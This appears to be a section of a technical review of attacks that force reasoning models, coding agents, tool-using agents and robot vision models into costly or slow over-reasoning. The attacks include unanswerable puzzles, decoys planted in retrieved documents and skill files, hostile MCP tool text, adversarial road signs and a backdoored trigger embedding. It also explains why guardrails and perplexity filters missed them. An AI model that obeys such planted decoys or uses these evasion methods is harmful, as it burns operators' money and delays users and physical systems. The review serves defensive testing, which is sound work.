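Much of the effect doesn't require training the model that writes the puzzles. Liu and colleagues also had the original Qwen3-8B write puzzles with its reasoning switched off, and these drew an average of 13,904 tokens, about three-quarters of the trained version's figure. On GPT-5, the untrained model's puzzles drew 6,400 tokens, compared with 6,783 for the trained model's. Operators should therefore expect this kind of token inflation even from users with little skill.

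Training the puzzle writer required full access to one open model but no contact with the targets, so an attacker can do this work offline, where the target's operator can't see it. Running a model on each new puzzle to measure how long it reasons becomes slow as the puzzles improve. In the researchers' test, the time rose from 23 seconds to 191. They instead trained a small predictor that estimates the length from the open model's internal state just after it has read the puzzle. The estimates were only moderately accurate, with a correlation of 0.56 on new puzzles, but the predictor picked the longer of two replies about 71% of the time.

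Filters missed almost all of these puzzles because they are readable text. A perplexity filter combined with a GPT-4o judge flagged 0.2% of the 512-token puzzles, and 1.6% when the judge could also read the first 2,000 tokens of each reply. But the researchers had told the judge to treat puzzles and complex reasoning tasks as normal and unsolvable constraints as malicious, so it would have had to solve a puzzle, or nearly solve it, to classify it. Stricter instructions might catch more attacks, though they would also flag ordinary users who send puzzles.

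Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Overthink*, turned ordinary mathematics problems into unanswerable ones. They split the problems into facts and questions, then used a genetic search, which recombines candidates and keeps the most successful, until the question no longer followed from the facts. The attacker needs only the target's replies, and about 60 were enough.

Their headline figure, a 26-fold increase, compares the longest reply under attack with the longest reply to the original problems, for one model (DeepSeek-R1) on one set of problems (MATH, which contains competition-level questions). On the same set, the average reply grew by a factor of 3.9 for OpenAI's o3, 4.2 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 3.6 for Qwen3-Thinking.

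DeepSeek-R1's baseline in that test was also unusually low. Its normal replies averaged 355 tokens, but in another experiment in the same paper they averaged 1,259 on problems from the same set. Using the second baseline would reduce its average increase from 25 times to 7. Each test started from only ten problems, so a few easy ones can change the ratio a lot. Wang and colleagues repeated the attack ten times on each set, using a model they don't name, and the average increase was between 8 and 11 times, which is a better guide than 26.

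As with the untrained puzzle writer, a simpler method achieved part of the effect. In the repeated runs on MATH, the original problems drew 2,445 tokens on average, compared with 8,718 when a necessary fact was removed and 19,828 with the full search. The search also lengthened replies outside mathematics, by about six times on coding tasks, four on scientific reasoning and three on open-ended conversation.

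The questions transferred to some models better than others. Wang and colleagues ran the search on Qwen3-14B, a small open model, and sent the resulting questions unchanged to the four larger models. Replies averaged 2.6 to 7.1 times their normal length on o3, but only 1.7 to 2.3 times on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Both papers describe another attack, ThinkTrap (2025), which also uses only the target's responses to search for prompts that produce long replies. Neither study ran it for comparison. Wang and colleagues say its prompts are hard to read, but Liu and colleagues class it among the attacks that look natural enough to evade filters. An operator would need to test ThinkTrap's prompts to know whether a perplexity filter helps.

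### Doubt words and stopping signals

Reasoning models often write "Wait" or "Alternatively" before they switch to another line of reasoning, and they stop when they produce a mark that ends the reasoning. An attacker with access to a model's parameters can look for text that makes these words more likely and the end mark less likely.

Si, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Excessive Reasoning Attack on Reasoning LLMs*, did both by adding ten tokens to the end of each question. They tested two small models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on 50 questions from each of two sets of math word problems.

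They report that reasoning became three to nine times as long. The ninefold increase was for the smaller model on GSM8K, where reasoning rose from 169 to 1,531 tokens. The answers became shorter, however, so the whole reply became only 3.6 times as long, rising from 479 to 1,724 tokens. Latency also rose by a factor of 3.6, and energy use by a factor of 3.2. An operator planning capacity would need the 3.6 figure, since the ninefold figure doesn't account for the shorter answers.

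Accuracy on the same questions rose from 82% to 88% on the smaller model and from 70% to 92% on the larger one. Anyone monitoring only answer quality would have thought the service had improved. Ten random tokens did not lengthen either model's reasoning on these questions, so the effect came from the particular tokens that Si and colleagues found.

They also measured how much each part of the attack contributed on the larger model. Steering the model towards a long sample of reasoning produced 1,100 reasoning tokens on average. Also encouraging doubt words raised this to 1,169, and discouraging the stopping signals instead raised it to 1,447. Doing all three produced 1,914. Encouraging doubt words had much more effect when the stopping signals were also discouraged, adding 467 tokens rather than 69.

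Wang and colleagues' search favoured questions that drew many doubt words as well as long replies. The resulting replies were 18% to 150% longer, depending on the problem set, than when the search favoured length alone. Unlike Si and colleagues, they didn't need access to the model's parameters, because they only counted words in its output.

Attacks on stopping signals transferred poorly to other models. The tokens that Si and colleagues found on the small models made replies from o1-mini and o3-mini 1.6 to 2.5 times as long, adding 245 to 647 tokens. On DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, the tokens from one small model lengthened replies by 20% to 30%, while the tokens from the other shortened them slightly. Si and colleagues suggest that the first set worked better because those models split text into tokens in the same way. These increases are small compared with the thousands of tokens that puzzles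 added on other commercial models, though Si and colleagues call the transfer strong.

An older attack, Engorgio, also works by making a model less likely to end its reply, and it did even worse. When Liu and colleagues sent its prompts to their ten models, replies averaged between 282 and 731 tokens, fewer than for an ordinary SimpleQA question.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) extended the doubt-word idea in *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model*. A model converts each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, before processing it. The researchers computed an artificial embedding that made the model tend to write a doubt word after each finished sentence. When they placed it before each of 50 mathematics problems, an 8-billion-parameter model reached the 4,000-token limit on all 50, compared with only one without the embedding.

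The average reply grew from 921 tokens to 4,000, a factor of 4.3. That ratio depends on the token limit the researchers chose. If the model had kept going until it reached an 8,000-token limit, the ratio would have been about 8.7.

A user can type only real tokens, and the attack stopped working when the researchers replaced the artificial embedding with those of the nearest real tokens. They therefore planted the artificial embedding in the model itself and tied it to a trigger phrase, so the victim would have to download and deploy the altered model. The attack then drove four open models to their token limits on three test sets, and the models behaved almost normally when the phrase was absent.

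This makes Deadlock a backdoor, like BadReasoner and BadThink, which also lengthen reasoning. A user of a commercial chatbot can't carry it out unless the provider has deployed a tampered model.

### What the extra tokens cost

If output costs $10 per million tokens, the average reply in Liu and colleagues' data would cost 1.2 cents for SimpleQA, 11.9 cents for AIME and 18.8 cents for an attack. A thousand attack requests would cost $188.

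ReasoningBomb assumes an attacker with a flat-rate subscription that limits the number of messages, so the provider bears the cost. At the assumed price, a $20 monthly fee covers 1,727 factual questions, 168 AIME problems or 107 attack requests. If the plan allows 100 attack requests a day, an attacker who sends the maximum for 30 days uses $563 of computing. The provider's true cost is probably lower, since the assumed price includes a profit.

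An honest customer who sent 3,000 AIME problems on the same plan would cost the provider $358. Much of the potential loss therefore comes from selling a large allowance of long reasoning at a fixed price. The hostile puzzles cost about 57% more than the worst honest case. The attacker can multiply the loss by opening more accounts, but must pay another $20 for each one.

These attacks can also slow service for other customers who share the machines. Liu and colleagues simulated a server that handled one request at a time and mixed their puzzles with SimpleQA questions. When 10% of requests were attacks and replies could reach about 32,000 tokens, the attacks took 64% of the computing time, and ordinary requests served per minute fell from 8.5 to 4.3. When 1% of requests were attacks, they still took 21% of the time.

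This result depends on the baseline as well. If a share m of requests are attacks and each takes k times as long as an ordinary one, the attacks use

m · k / (m · k + 1 − m)

of the computing time. With m at 10%, a share of 64% implies that k is about 16, which matches the SimpleQA column in the table. If ordinary requests were like SimpleBench questions (k = 4.4), the same attacks would take about 33%. If they were like AIME problems (k = 1.6), the share would be about 15%. Handling one request at a time also exaggerates the delay, because a commercial server usually processes many requests together and a long one need not block the rest.

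### Evidence from commercial models

None of these studies tested a model released in 2026. Liu and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, Wang and colleagues used o3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and Si and colleagues used o1-mini and o3-mini. On these models, unanswerable puzzles worked best, usually making replies several times longer, although some had little effect on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Added strings had much weaker effects, and the large increases that Si and colleagues measured came only from small open models whose parameters they could read. Deadlock worked only on open models that the researchers had altered.

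Puzzles are the most likely of these attacks to work on current models, because they require no knowledge of the target's internals. Their effect could still differ considerably between models. GPT-5 wrote much shorter replies to the puzzles than Claude or Gemini did, but the researchers ran it only at medium effort, so the difference may come from that setting or from the model itself.

The tests also provide little evidence about the deliberation trigger, because Liu and colleagues switched on reasoning for Claude and Gemini in advance, with a budget of 32,000 tokens. They measured how long the models reasoned once a puzzle was on the slow path, but not how often a trigger would send it there. When a product chooses the path itself, the average number of tokens an attack request uses also depends on p, now the share of attack requests that reach the slow path. If a trigger sends 60% of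 puzzles there, and slow replies average 18,759 tokens and fast ones 500, the average is about 11,500 tokens. A trigger that recognised a puzzle as unanswerable could lower p, but one that responds only to apparent difficulty would probably send most puzzles to the slow path.

A tester can measure both factors on a current product by leaving the trigger on its normal setting and mixing the puzzles with trivial and hard questions. Running 150 puzzles three times each, as Liu and colleagues did on the open models, would cost about $84 per effort level at the price assumed above. A model that reasons longer would cost more to test, so the tester should set a spending limit first.

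## Measuring how much reasoning hostile documents, tools and signs can force

Search assistants, coding agents and robots with cameras all read text that their users did not write. An attacker can make these systems reason at length by controlling some of that text, without having an account or sending a request. The user, who asked an ordinary question, waits longer and may also pay for the extra reasoning.

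In *OVERTHINK*, Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025) planted decoy problems in documents that an application retrieves and gives to the model along with the user's question. The decoys are unrelated to the question and take long reasoning to solve. The model works through the decoy in its reasoning and then answers the user's question much as it would have anyway. Most products hide the reasoning, so the user sees a normal answer that took longer than usual, and the application's operator gets a larger bill.

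### Decoys in retrieved documents

Decoy problems that are easier for people can draw more reasoning from models. Across o1, o1-mini and DeepSeek-R1, a Sudoku puzzle drew 21,080 reasoning tokens on average, while problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad drew 8,923. Kumar and colleagues suggest that models explore less when they can't verify their own steps, and keep backtracking on long tasks made of small, checkable steps.

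The planted text must also give the model a convincing reason to solve the decoy. Without one, the model's reasoning sometimes included a remark that the request looked improper, and the model answered the question without doing the extra work. This may be why the hostile puzzles from the previous section did poorly here. On o1, Liu and colleagues' attack raised reasoning from 920 tokens to only 1,100, while OverThink raised it to 13,500.

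Kumar and colleagues then tried one general decoy on nine models and three sets of questions. SQuAD contains questions about short Wikipedia passages, FreshQA contains factual questions paired with long web articles, and MuSR contains puzzles that require reasoning over a story. The table shows the results for o1.

| Questions | Normal reasoning tokens | With the decoy | Tokens added | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
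| SQuAD | 160 | 7,440 | 7,280 | 46× |
| FreshQA | 570 | 7,150 | 6,580 | 13× |
| MuSR, object placement | 720 | 7,320 | 6,600 | 10× |
| MuSR, team allocation | 1,180 | 7,540 | 6,360 | 6× |
| MuSR, murder mysteries | 1,300 | 7,710 | 6,410 | 6× |

The decoy added between 6,360 and 7,280 tokens regardless of what the user asked. The increase was 46-fold on SQuAD because its questions need almost no reasoning. An operator can estimate the extra token usage better by adding about 7,000 tokens to each affected request than by multiplying normal usage by 46.

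On MuSR, o4-mini had the highest ratio, 12×. Its reasoning rose from 290 tokens to 3,530, less than half of what o1 used. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning at most doubled on MuSR but grew by a factor of 20 on SQuAD.

The claim that answers stay correct under the attack mostly holds. Across the nine models and five kinds of question, accuracy changed by more than ten points in only one of 45 comparisons (Claude 3.7 on the murder mysteries, from 80% to 66%). It fell in 30 comparisons and rose in nine, and the average loss was about two points. A user would not notice a loss that small, though a large operator might see it in quality statistics.

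### General and tailored decoys

Those tests used a context-agnostic decoy, which the attacker writes once and can paste into any page without knowing what users will ask. A context-aware decoy takes more work because the attacker ties the problem to the subject of one page, so that the facts a reader needs seem to depend on solving it. The extra work makes sense for a page that many people's assistants will retrieve.

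Tailored decoys increased reasoning considerably more than general ones. On 50 FreshQA questions, the general decoy increased GPT-5's reasoning from 560 tokens to 3,600, and a tailored one increased it to 13,600. After an automated search for better decoys, these increased to 11,900 and 15,500. Elsewhere in the paper, Kumar and colleagues write that general decoys cause the larger increase, which their own results contradict. The strongest version was also easier to notice, as a score for keeping decoy material out of the answer fell from 100% to 90% on GPT-5 and to 80% on DeepSeek-R1.

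OverThink first appeared in February 2025 and has since gained new models and experiments, so its headline figures differ between versions. They also differ within the current version. The abstract gives a 13-fold increase on FreshQA, for the general decoy on o1, while the conclusion gives 27-fold, for the tailored decoy on GPT-5. For coding agents, the abstract gives 17-fold, but the highest average in the detailed results is 12.7-fold. Anyone quoting a figure should name the model, the type of decoy and the version of the paper.

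The revision adds results on models released in 2026, which the studies of hostile users lacked. Claude Fable 5 spent 3,900 reasoning tokens under attack, compared with 1,710 for Claude 3.7. Kumar and colleagues conclude that newer models are more vulnerable. The token counts alone don't establish that, since a newer model may also reason longer about ordinary questions, but the operator still pays for the extra tokens. The researchers give a price of $50 per million tokens for Fable 5, so 3,900 tokens cost about 20 cents.

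Lowering the effort setting reduced token use but didn't stop the attack. With a decoy present, o1 used 4,940 tokens at low effort, 7,310 at medium and 10,180 at high. These totals were 14×, 10× and 13× what it used without a decoy, so a tester who looked only at the ratios would pick low effort as the most vulnerable setting, even though it used the fewest tokens.

Pictures had a smaller effect. Kumar and colleagues added irrelevant detail to 15 images, such as an unusual art style or text in another language, and asked simple questions about the object shown. Reasoning rose by a factor of 2.7 on Kimi K2.6, 2.2 on GPT-5 and 1.5 on Claude Sonnet 5.

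### Why filters missed the decoys

Kumar and colleagues tested Lakera, GA Guard and Llama Guard, three guardrails (programs that screen text for attacks). None flagged a decoy. Guardrails look for harmful content or the usual signs of a jailbreak, and a mathematics problem has neither.

Filtering asks a model to keep only the parts of a document that bear on the user's question. With GPT-4o as the filter, tailored decoys no longer lengthened reasoning, which fell to 450 tokens, compared with 540 for an unattacked request. But accuracy on the MuSR questions dropped from 60% to 30% or 40% (the paper gives both), presumably because the filter removed needed facts along with the decoy. Decoys are tailored so that the user gets a worse answer even if the defence removes them. With general decoys, reasoning stayed at about 3,000 tokens and accuracy fell to zero. The answers dealt only with the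 decoy, apparently because GPT-4o had kept the planted problem and removed the story.

Paraphrasing, where a model rewrites each document before the main model reads it, worked better than the researchers' description of "largely ineffective" suggests. With the general decoy, it cut reasoning to 250 tokens, and accuracy was 50%. With the tailored decoy, the main model used 820 reasoning tokens, 1.5 times the normal figure, and accuracy was 40%.

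These results are rough. Every accuracy figure is a multiple of ten, so the researchers may have used as few as ten questions. Without any defence, accuracy was oddly higher under attack (100%) than without an attack (60%). The researchers also did not report testing the filter or the paraphraser on clean documents, which is the test an operator needs most because nearly all the documents a defence rewrites will be harmless.

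### Coding agents

Kumar and colleagues tested coding agents by planting decoys in three kinds of file the agents read: a project's README, its source code, and skill files, which hold instructions for a type of task. The agents were OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.4, Claude Code running Sonnet 4.5, and OpenCode running Kimi K2.6. Each had to write small programs, such as a blackjack game, and every finished program passed its tests.

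The researchers conclude from the reasoning tokens that Claude Code resisted best. Its reasoning barely changed when the decoy was in the source code. But some agents solved the decoy by writing extra programs, and the tokens for those programs count as output, not reasoning. The table lists the increase in reasoning tokens first, then the increase in reasoning and output tokens combined.

| Agent | Decoy in README | Decoy in source code | Decoy in skill file |
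|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 3.9× / 3.4× | 4.0× / 2.9× | 4.3× / 3.8× |
| Claude Code | 1.4× / 2.5× | 1.1× / 2.0× | 2.8× / 4.1× |
| OpenCode | 12.1× / 10.1× | 10.1× / 9.6× | 12.7× / 10.6× |

For skill files, Claude Code's token use grew slightly more than Codex's. The combined figures assume that the output and reasoning counts don't overlap. If output already includes reasoning for Codex and Claude Code, the combined figures change by no more than about 0.1. The averages also hide large differences between tasks. In one example with OpenCode, the number of tokens rose from 215 to 9,693, a factor of 45.

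### Tools that keep an agent calling

A hostile tool can lengthen an agent's whole task, while a decoy in a document lengthens one reply or a few. Agents often reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that lets anyone run a server offering a tool. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Max Tokens*, turned harmless tool servers into hostile ones by changing only the text that an agent reads, such as descriptions and progress messages. Each tool kept its name and functions and still returned the right result, but only after leading the agent through a series of calls, each containing thousands of tokens of filler.

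Zhou and colleagues tested six models on two collections of tool-use tasks. The largest increase was 658-fold, for Mistral Large, which generated 57,255 output tokens on a task that normally takes 87. The smallest was 65-fold, for Seed-32B, but only because that model normally uses 1,298 tokens. Under attack it generated 85,037, more than Mistral did. All twelve combinations of model and task collection generated between about 57,000 and 90,000 tokens per task under attack.

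Capping each reply at 16,384 tokens did not prevent this, because a chain of six calls can use six times that many. Agents under attack both produced the long chain and finished the task correctly in 76% to 96% of cases.

The 658-fold figure counts output tokens only, so it is not quite the increase in the bill. An agent also reads its earlier calls again each time it continues, and the customer pays for that input. If an agent makes n calls of L tokens each and then writes its answer, it re-reads

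L · n · (n + 1) / 2

tokens along the way. Six calls of 10,000 tokens produce 60,000 tokens of output and 210,000 of repeated input. If output costs $10 per million tokens and input $2, that comes to 60 cents for output and 42 cents for input. Zhou and colleagues treat the growth in input as secondary, but in this example it makes up two-fifths of the cost. Many providers charge less for text that a model has read before, which would shrink it.

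The attack also slowed the system for people who were not using the tool. On a machine with eight graphics processors and 25 requests running at once, hostile tasks filled 35% to 74% of the memory that holds ongoing conversations, compared with less than 1% normally. An ordinary workload on the same machine ran about 50% slower on average and 66% slower in the worst case.

Detection depended on which text the monitor checked and what it counted as abnormal. Zhou and colleagues gave the whole record of each task to two safety models, Qwen-Guard and Llama Guard, and also asked the agents' own models whether to stop. These checks flagged fewer than 3% of the tool attacks. The two safety models did often flag OverThink's decoys, which Llama Guard had missed in Kumar and colleagues' test, but Zhou and colleagues used a different set-up, with the decoys in the user's request and everything that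 followed included in the guard's input. A perplexity filter also failed to detect the tool attack. The researchers set its threshold at the highest perplexity they found in any ordinary tool description, and the hostile text stayed well below that.

Optimisation mattered less than the headline suggests, because a hostile template that the researchers wrote by hand, without any search, drew 33,000 to 71,000 tokens per task. The agent finished correctly less often with this template (50% to 88% of the time), but an attacker who tolerates some failed tasks needs little optimisation.

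Zhou and colleagues ran these tests in a simulator, using tasks that need only one tool and tools that return fixed results. Real agents use several tools and may drop one that keeps prompting them for more. *Clawdrain* (2026) applies the same kind of attack to OpenClaw agents. Tech Times' *AI Agents Can Be Tricked Into Burning Cash* (2026) interprets this as a sign that the technique works beyond one set-up.

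### Signs that delay a robot

Some robots decide what to do next using a vision-language model, which processes images and text together, so any writing in view of the camera becomes part of the input. In *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems*, a study from Michigan Technological University, Han, Wu and Chen (2026) looked for readable signs that make such a model reason for longer before it acts. The effective signs added competing demands, such as a calculation and a moral dilemma, to the driving decision the model had to make.

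The researchers tuned the signs on one model, Gemma3, and then added the four best to 3,000 road photographs that they had not used before. The largest average slowdown was 6.96×, on Gemma3. The signs also slowed two models not used in the tuning, Qwen3-VL by 1.8 to 3.1 times and Kimi-VL by 1.15 to 2.2 times. The sign that slowed Gemma3 most was one of the weaker ones on Kimi-VL. The 6.96× figure therefore applies to an attacker who knows which model the robot runs, has a copy to practise on and picks the best of several signs. Help Net Security's *An AI overthinking attack can tie a robot up* makes the same point about the tuning.

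Han and colleagues also report a figure of 16.75× for Gemma3, from a subset of 100 photographs. The full test is more reliable, but the difference between the two figures shows how much the result depends on the scene.

A long paragraph about an unrelated subject changed response times by 4% at most. The researchers printed attack texts from earlier work on chatbots onto the photographs. ThinkTrap's prompts had no effect on any model, and OverThink's decoys slowed only Gemma3, by a factor of 2.4 to 3.8.

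The researchers also printed a sign on A3 paper and stood it about two metres from the camera of a small, stationary robot car. Kimi-VL, which had seemed the safest of the three models in the photograph tests, now slowed the most, by 4.7 times, while the other two slowed by about two times. But the test used one sign in one room, with three repetitions, so it can't establish a ranking either.

Testers can tell little about danger from a ratio until they convert it into seconds. On the slowest 5% of the photographs, the signs added at least 29.5 seconds for Kimi-VL, 36.7 for Gemma3 and 69.5 for Qwen3-VL. In one example, a model took 8.2 seconds with harmless text in view and 47.7 seconds with a hostile sign. A delivery robot moving at 1.5 metres per second would cover 12 metres in the first case and 72 in the second, if it kept moving while it waited for the model. A car at 50 km/h would cover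 114 metres even without the attack, so this set-up is too slow to decide when to brake.

Whether a delay causes harm depends on the rest of the machine. Let D be the time by which a decision must arrive, T_model the model's normal response time and T_other the time that the camera, planning and motors need. The machine can tolerate a slowdown of up to

(D − T_other) / T_model.

If the deadline is 6 seconds, the model normally takes 2 seconds and everything else takes 1 second, the model can take at most 2.5 times as long as normal. Kimi-VL would stay within this limit for the average photograph but miss the deadline in front of the printed sign. Gu and colleagues add that delays can accumulate across decisions, and that the outcome also depends on what the machine does when an answer is late. Stopping is safe in a warehouse aisle but perhaps not on a level crossing, and it gives the attacker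 an easy way to immobilise the robot.

Help Net Security calls the defence nearly free, because a time limit and a simpler fallback policy would end the long reasoning. Han and colleagues proposed these measures but did not test them.

### What to add to a chatbot test

A tester can send hostile text to a chatbot as a message, but for a system that reads outside material, the tester has to plant the text where an attacker could put it and let the system find it. OverThink measures the attack after the application has already retrieved the poisoned page. If the application retrieves that page for 2% of questions, a decoy that adds 6,580 tokens raises the average by about 130 tokens per question, which is 23% of o1's normal reasoning on FreshQA. The tester should therefore report both how often the system picks up the planted text and what happens when it does. The control is harmless text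 of the same length in the same place.

Testers need separate attack texts for each kind of input. The results on o1 and on the road photographs show that a text effective as a user's message may fail in a document or on a sign, so a system that passes a chatbot test may still be vulnerable through the files it reads.

The planted material may also affect whether the model uses slow reasoning at all. These studies did not measure that, and neither did the studies of hostile users, so the tester should record how often the same question triggers slow reasoning with and without the planted material. Kumar and colleagues suggest estimating the necessary effort from the user's question alone, so that the attacker's text cannot influence the estimate. They did not test this, and it would misjudge the effort needed for a short question about a difficult document.

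For an agent, the tester should add up the cost of the whole task, including every call, the input the agent re-reads and any programs it writes and runs. The tester should then compare this total with those from many clean runs of the same task, because agents also overspend without an attacker. *Persistent Billable State* (2026), a paper on attacks that run up agents' bills, cites a catalogue of 63 incidents in which agents exceeded their budgets.

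If the system has a deadline, the share of decisions that miss it matters more than the average delay. Rare misses take many runs to find. A tester who sees no late decisions in 300 independent runs can claim, with 95% confidence, only that fewer than 1% would be late under those conditions. For a machine that makes a decision every ten seconds, 1% is about 86 late decisions a day.

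## Judging a trigger against an attacker who knows its cues

A simple argument that an attacker can fool any deliberation trigger has plausible steps, but each step has exceptions that a defender can use. According to the argument, a trigger saves money only if it does less computation than the reasoning it avoids, so it extracts less information from each request. The trigger will therefore classify as routine some requests that long reasoning would catch, and an attacker who knows its cues can search for them.

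### Where the argument holds and where it fails

Let a fast answer cost 1 unit and a slow one 10. If a share p of requests goes to the slow path, the trigger pays for itself as long as

c_trigger < (1 − p) · (c_slow − c_fast).

When p is 10%, the trigger saves something as long as it uses less than 8.1 units, so it could reason for almost as long as the slow path. A trigger that used 2 units, twice as much as a fast answer, would bring the average to 3.9 units, well below the 10 units of always reasoning. Operators usually choose triggers that use much less because they want the largest saving, and the argument is strongest against those triggers.

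The second step has a formal counterpart in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025), which shows, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that filters separate from a model face serious computational barriers, whether they screen prompts or answers. It concludes that developers can't put the intelligence in one component and the judgement in another. For example, a harmful request could be locked in a puzzle that takes a minute of computing to open. A filter that has only a hundredth of a second can't read the request, but the model behind it can.

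This worst-case result doesn't establish how easily an ordinary attacker could write such a request. A trigger's task is also easier than a filter's, because a trigger can send a text it can't interpret to the slow path, while a filter must either block or pass it. If the trigger does this, the attacker needs a request that defeats it and also looks ordinary.

*Adaptive and Explicit &lt;safe&gt;* (Miao, Li and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence that reasoning reveals danger that a first look misses. The researchers took harmful requests that two open models had just answered, gave each model the request again with its own reasoning, and asked it to assess the safety. The models identified the risk in 45% to 100% of cases. (The 100%, for Qwen3-8B, probably rests on a single request, because that model had failed on only 0.5% of a 200-request set.) On the second look, however, each model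 had its reasoning and had also been told to look for danger. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of these two changes, and a trigger that uses little compute could also look for danger.

The third step fails when the slow path would have missed the request too, as often happens with requests that hide their purpose.

The argument also assumes that the attacker controls the cue. Suppose a bank's assistant reasons at length whenever it is about to move more than $1,000. A thief who wants $5,000 can word the request in any way, but no wording will prevent the reasoning, because the amount triggers it. This is true even though checking the amount takes almost no compute and uses far less information than the reasoning does.

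A trigger can also recognise routine requests instead of dangerous ones. If the fast path can do only a few harmless things, such as giving opening hours, a disguised request that reaches it can get only a harmless response.

### Networks that stop early

Researchers tested a similar switch before reasoning models existed. A multi-exit network is a neural network with small classifiers attached at several points along its sequence of layers. The trigger is the network's own confidence. If a classifier's confidence passes a threshold, the network stops and returns that classifier's answer, so easy inputs use only a few layers and hard ones use them all.

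In *A Panda?*, Hong, Kaya and colleagues (2020) attacked four such image networks with a method called DeepSloth. It alters an image imperceptibly so that every internal classifier rates all the possible labels about equally likely. No classifier is then confident, so the network runs to the end. The researchers measured the damage by efficacy, a score that is near 1 when most inputs leave very early and 0 when the network never uses its exits. DeepSloth cut efficacy by 90% to 100%. When a small device ran the first layers and a cloud server ran the rest, the attack made responses take 1.5 to 5 times as long. A single alteration applied to every image cut efficacy by only 5% to 45%.

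The same paper also has evidence of suppression. Before building DeepSloth, Hong and colleagues tried existing attacks that aim only to cause wrong labels, and many of these made the networks stop earlier. One raised the efficacy of a ResNet-56 network from 0.52 to 0.82 while its accuracy fell from 87% to 1%, because the network became confident in wrong answers after a few layers. An attacker can push confidence in either direction, so a cascade that escalates only low-confidence answers has the same weakness.

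ILFO, another attack from 2020, made image networks that can skip layers use more of them. *Dynamic Transformers Provide a False Sense of Efficiency* (2023) introduced SAME, an attack that makes multi-exit language models exit later. Gu and colleagues treat every point at which a model decides how much to compute as a possible target, and they note that sustained attacks can push computation up to or beyond that of a network without such savings. However, most of these attackers knew a lot about their targets. *Energy-Latency Attacks*, by Brachemi Meftah, Hamidouche and colleagues (2025), lists 19 attacks that make a model take more energy or time to run, and 16 of them assume full knowledge of the target.

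Coalson, Ritter and colleagues tested attackers with less knowledge, and some defences, in *BERT Lost Patience Won't Be Robust to Adversarial Slowdown* (2023). Their attack, WAFFLE, replaces words with near-synonyms until the internal classifiers become less confident. They tested it on three stopping rules for language models. The most complex rule considers past exits and predicted future ones, and its efficacy fell from 0.50 to 0.05 on one task. The simplest rule's efficacy fell less, and the researchers conclude that more complex rules are more vulnerable.

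Attack texts made on one model cut the efficacy of a second from 0.50 to 0.25 when the two differed only in the random starting point of their training. Efficacy fell from 0.50 to 0.29 against a model with a different stopping rule, and from 0.22 to 0.21 against one with a different architecture. The attacker therefore needed to know the architecture more than the stopping rule.

Adversarial training, which adds attacked examples to the training data, did not help. The trained models' efficacy on ordinary text dropped to 0.04. The attack could no longer slow them because they had almost stopped using their early exits. Loosening the stopping rule to recover the savings raised one model's efficacy to 0.65, but it then chose correctly between two options only 53% of the time.

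Cleaning the input worked better. Coalson and colleagues asked ChatGPT to correct 50 attacked texts from each of two tasks. The corrections lowered the average exit layer in the 12-layer models from 11.5 to 7.5 on one task and from 9.6 to 7.1 on the other. Corrections from Grammarly, a grammar checker, changed these averages by 0.1 at most. But ChatGPT is far larger than the models it protected, so running it would take more computation than they do and far more than the early exits save, as we would expect from the cheap-trigger argument.

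### Moving the threshold

An operator who finds that disguised requests are getting past the trigger can lower its threshold. Suppose a trigger scores requests from 0 to 1, with ordinary requests spread evenly over that range and harmful ones scoring between 0.6 and 1. Suppose also that an attacker can shift a request's score by up to 0.3 in either direction without making the request useless.

| Threshold | Ordinary requests on the slow path | Average cost (units) | Ordinary requests a hostile user can get onto the slow path | Harmful requests still on the slow path after disguise |
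|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10% | 1.9 | 40% | 0% |
| 0.7 | 30% | 3.7 | 60% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 5.5 | 80% | 50% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 7.3 | 100% | 100% |

With the trigger set at 0.9, the system uses little compute, but every disguised harmful request stays on the fast path. At 0.3, all of those requests go to the slow path, but so does 70% of honest traffic, and a hostile user can get any request onto the slow path.

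In general, if the lowest-scoring harmful requests score h and the attacker can shift a score by Δ, the threshold must be no higher than h − Δ to catch them all. At that threshold, the attacker can push any request that scores above h − 2Δ onto the slow path. If Δ were 0.1 instead of 0.3, a threshold of 0.5 would catch every disguised request, and a hostile user could get only 60% of ordinary requests onto the slow path. Reducing Δ weakens both attacks, while moving the threshold weakens one and strengthens the other.

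Using one score for both difficulty and danger makes the conflict worse than it has to be. An operator can run a separate trigger for each and have the danger trigger start only a short safety check. An attacker who sets it off on purpose then wastes little computing.

### Keeping the cues secret

Secrecy helped in some of these tests. WAFFLE's texts failed on an unfamiliar architecture, and attacks on routers were weaker when the attacker had to develop them on a substitute. But anyone who can tell which path a request took, from the response time or the bill, can learn the cues by experiment. Coalson and colleagues tried each of 1,000 random words at the start of sentences from a tenth of a test set, and kept the word that slowed the model most. That word cut efficacy by 9% on the full set, or by 18% when repeated three times. The search needed only a measure of the slowdown, not knowledge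 of the training data.

The effect was small and the search took many requests, which an operator might notice. Keeping the cues secret therefore delays attackers. But a test result that relies on secrecy no longer holds once somebody works out the cues, so the people attacking the trigger in a test should be told them.

### Sending requests to the slow path at random

A random trigger has no cues to learn. Suppose 90% of requests go to the slow path whatever they contain. The average cost is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 1 = 9.1 units, compared with 10 for always reasoning. An attacker who sends a harmful request ten times gets it onto the fast path at least once with probability

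1 − 0.9^10 = 65%.

Sending 99% of requests to the slow path lowers the attacker's success rate to about 10%, but saves the operator less than 1% of the cost. Sending 50% saves 45%, but the attacker almost always succeeds.

In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) call the advantage an attacker gains by retrying against a randomised defence the Nag Factor. They studied an image classifier that takes a vote over several noisy copies of each picture. When an attacker kept resubmitting the same picture, the classifier was less robust if it drew fresh noise each time than if it reused the same noise. A fixed defence gives a repeated input the same result every time, so resubmitting it gains the attacker nothing.

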